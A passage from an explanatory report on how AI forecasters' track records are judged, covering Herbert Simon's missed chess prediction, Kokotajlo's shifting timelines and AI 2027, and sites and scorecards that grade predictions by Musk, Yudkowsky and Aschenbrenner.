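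Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to test, but they cover only part of the argument. Someone who predicts benchmark scores well probably understands how fast AI is improving, but this doesn't show that they are right about whether advanced AI will turn against people.

### Whether a missed date has cost anyone influence

Simon's career suggests that a prominent person's reputation can survive a missed prediction. In the late 1950s he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That took about forty years, but he still won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 1975 and a Nobel prize in 1978. His field fared worse in Britain, where the government cut much of its funding for AI research after the mathematician James Lighthill reported in 1973 that the work had not delivered what researchers had promised. Lighthill's criticisms went well beyond missed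 dates, so the cuts do not show how much harm a missed date does by itself.

Hinton is at least as influential now as he was before his prediction about radiologists failed. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. Eight months earlier, newspapers had described his move to later dates as a retreat. He had moved his forecasts earlier again by the time he testified, which may have helped his credibility. The closest example of someone who stopped listening is the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, who reportedly felt misled by AI 2027, but he had already dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent.

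These are all famous people, who are the most likely to be forgiven. If officials stopped inviting a lesser-known researcher whose predicted date had passed, outsiders would probably never hear about it. The most widely publicised short timelines also haven't run out yet, since AI 2027 has another year to go.

### Who chooses the predictions to grade

A forecaster's record can look very different depending on who selects the predictions. AI Forecast Ledger grades what it calls the "loudest" claims about AI, and of the five it has settled, it counts only one as correct. Loud claims tend to be extreme, so a low score is unsurprising. The misses include Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one hit is the prediction that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal, which the site credits to Yudkowsky, although he had said only that the chance was above 16%.

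"What 2026 Looks Like" is a flawed test of Kokotajlo's judgement, because many people made guesses about AI in 2021 and this essay became famous partly because it turned out well. AI 2027 is a fairer test, because it had a large audience before anyone knew how it would turn out. It is still difficult to score. The forecasting company FutureSearch found many parallels between the scenario and real events, but noted that there is no good way to measure how many details of a story were right.

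Graders can reduce the room for argument by stating in advance what evidence would reverse their verdicts. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for each of its verdicts on Leopold Aschenbrenner's major predictions. It rates three as on track, one (that open-source models would fade) as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to judge.

Asking everyone the same questions before the answers are known is even better, because nobody can then leave out their embarrassing predictions. The panel that Todd joined in August 2025 does this.
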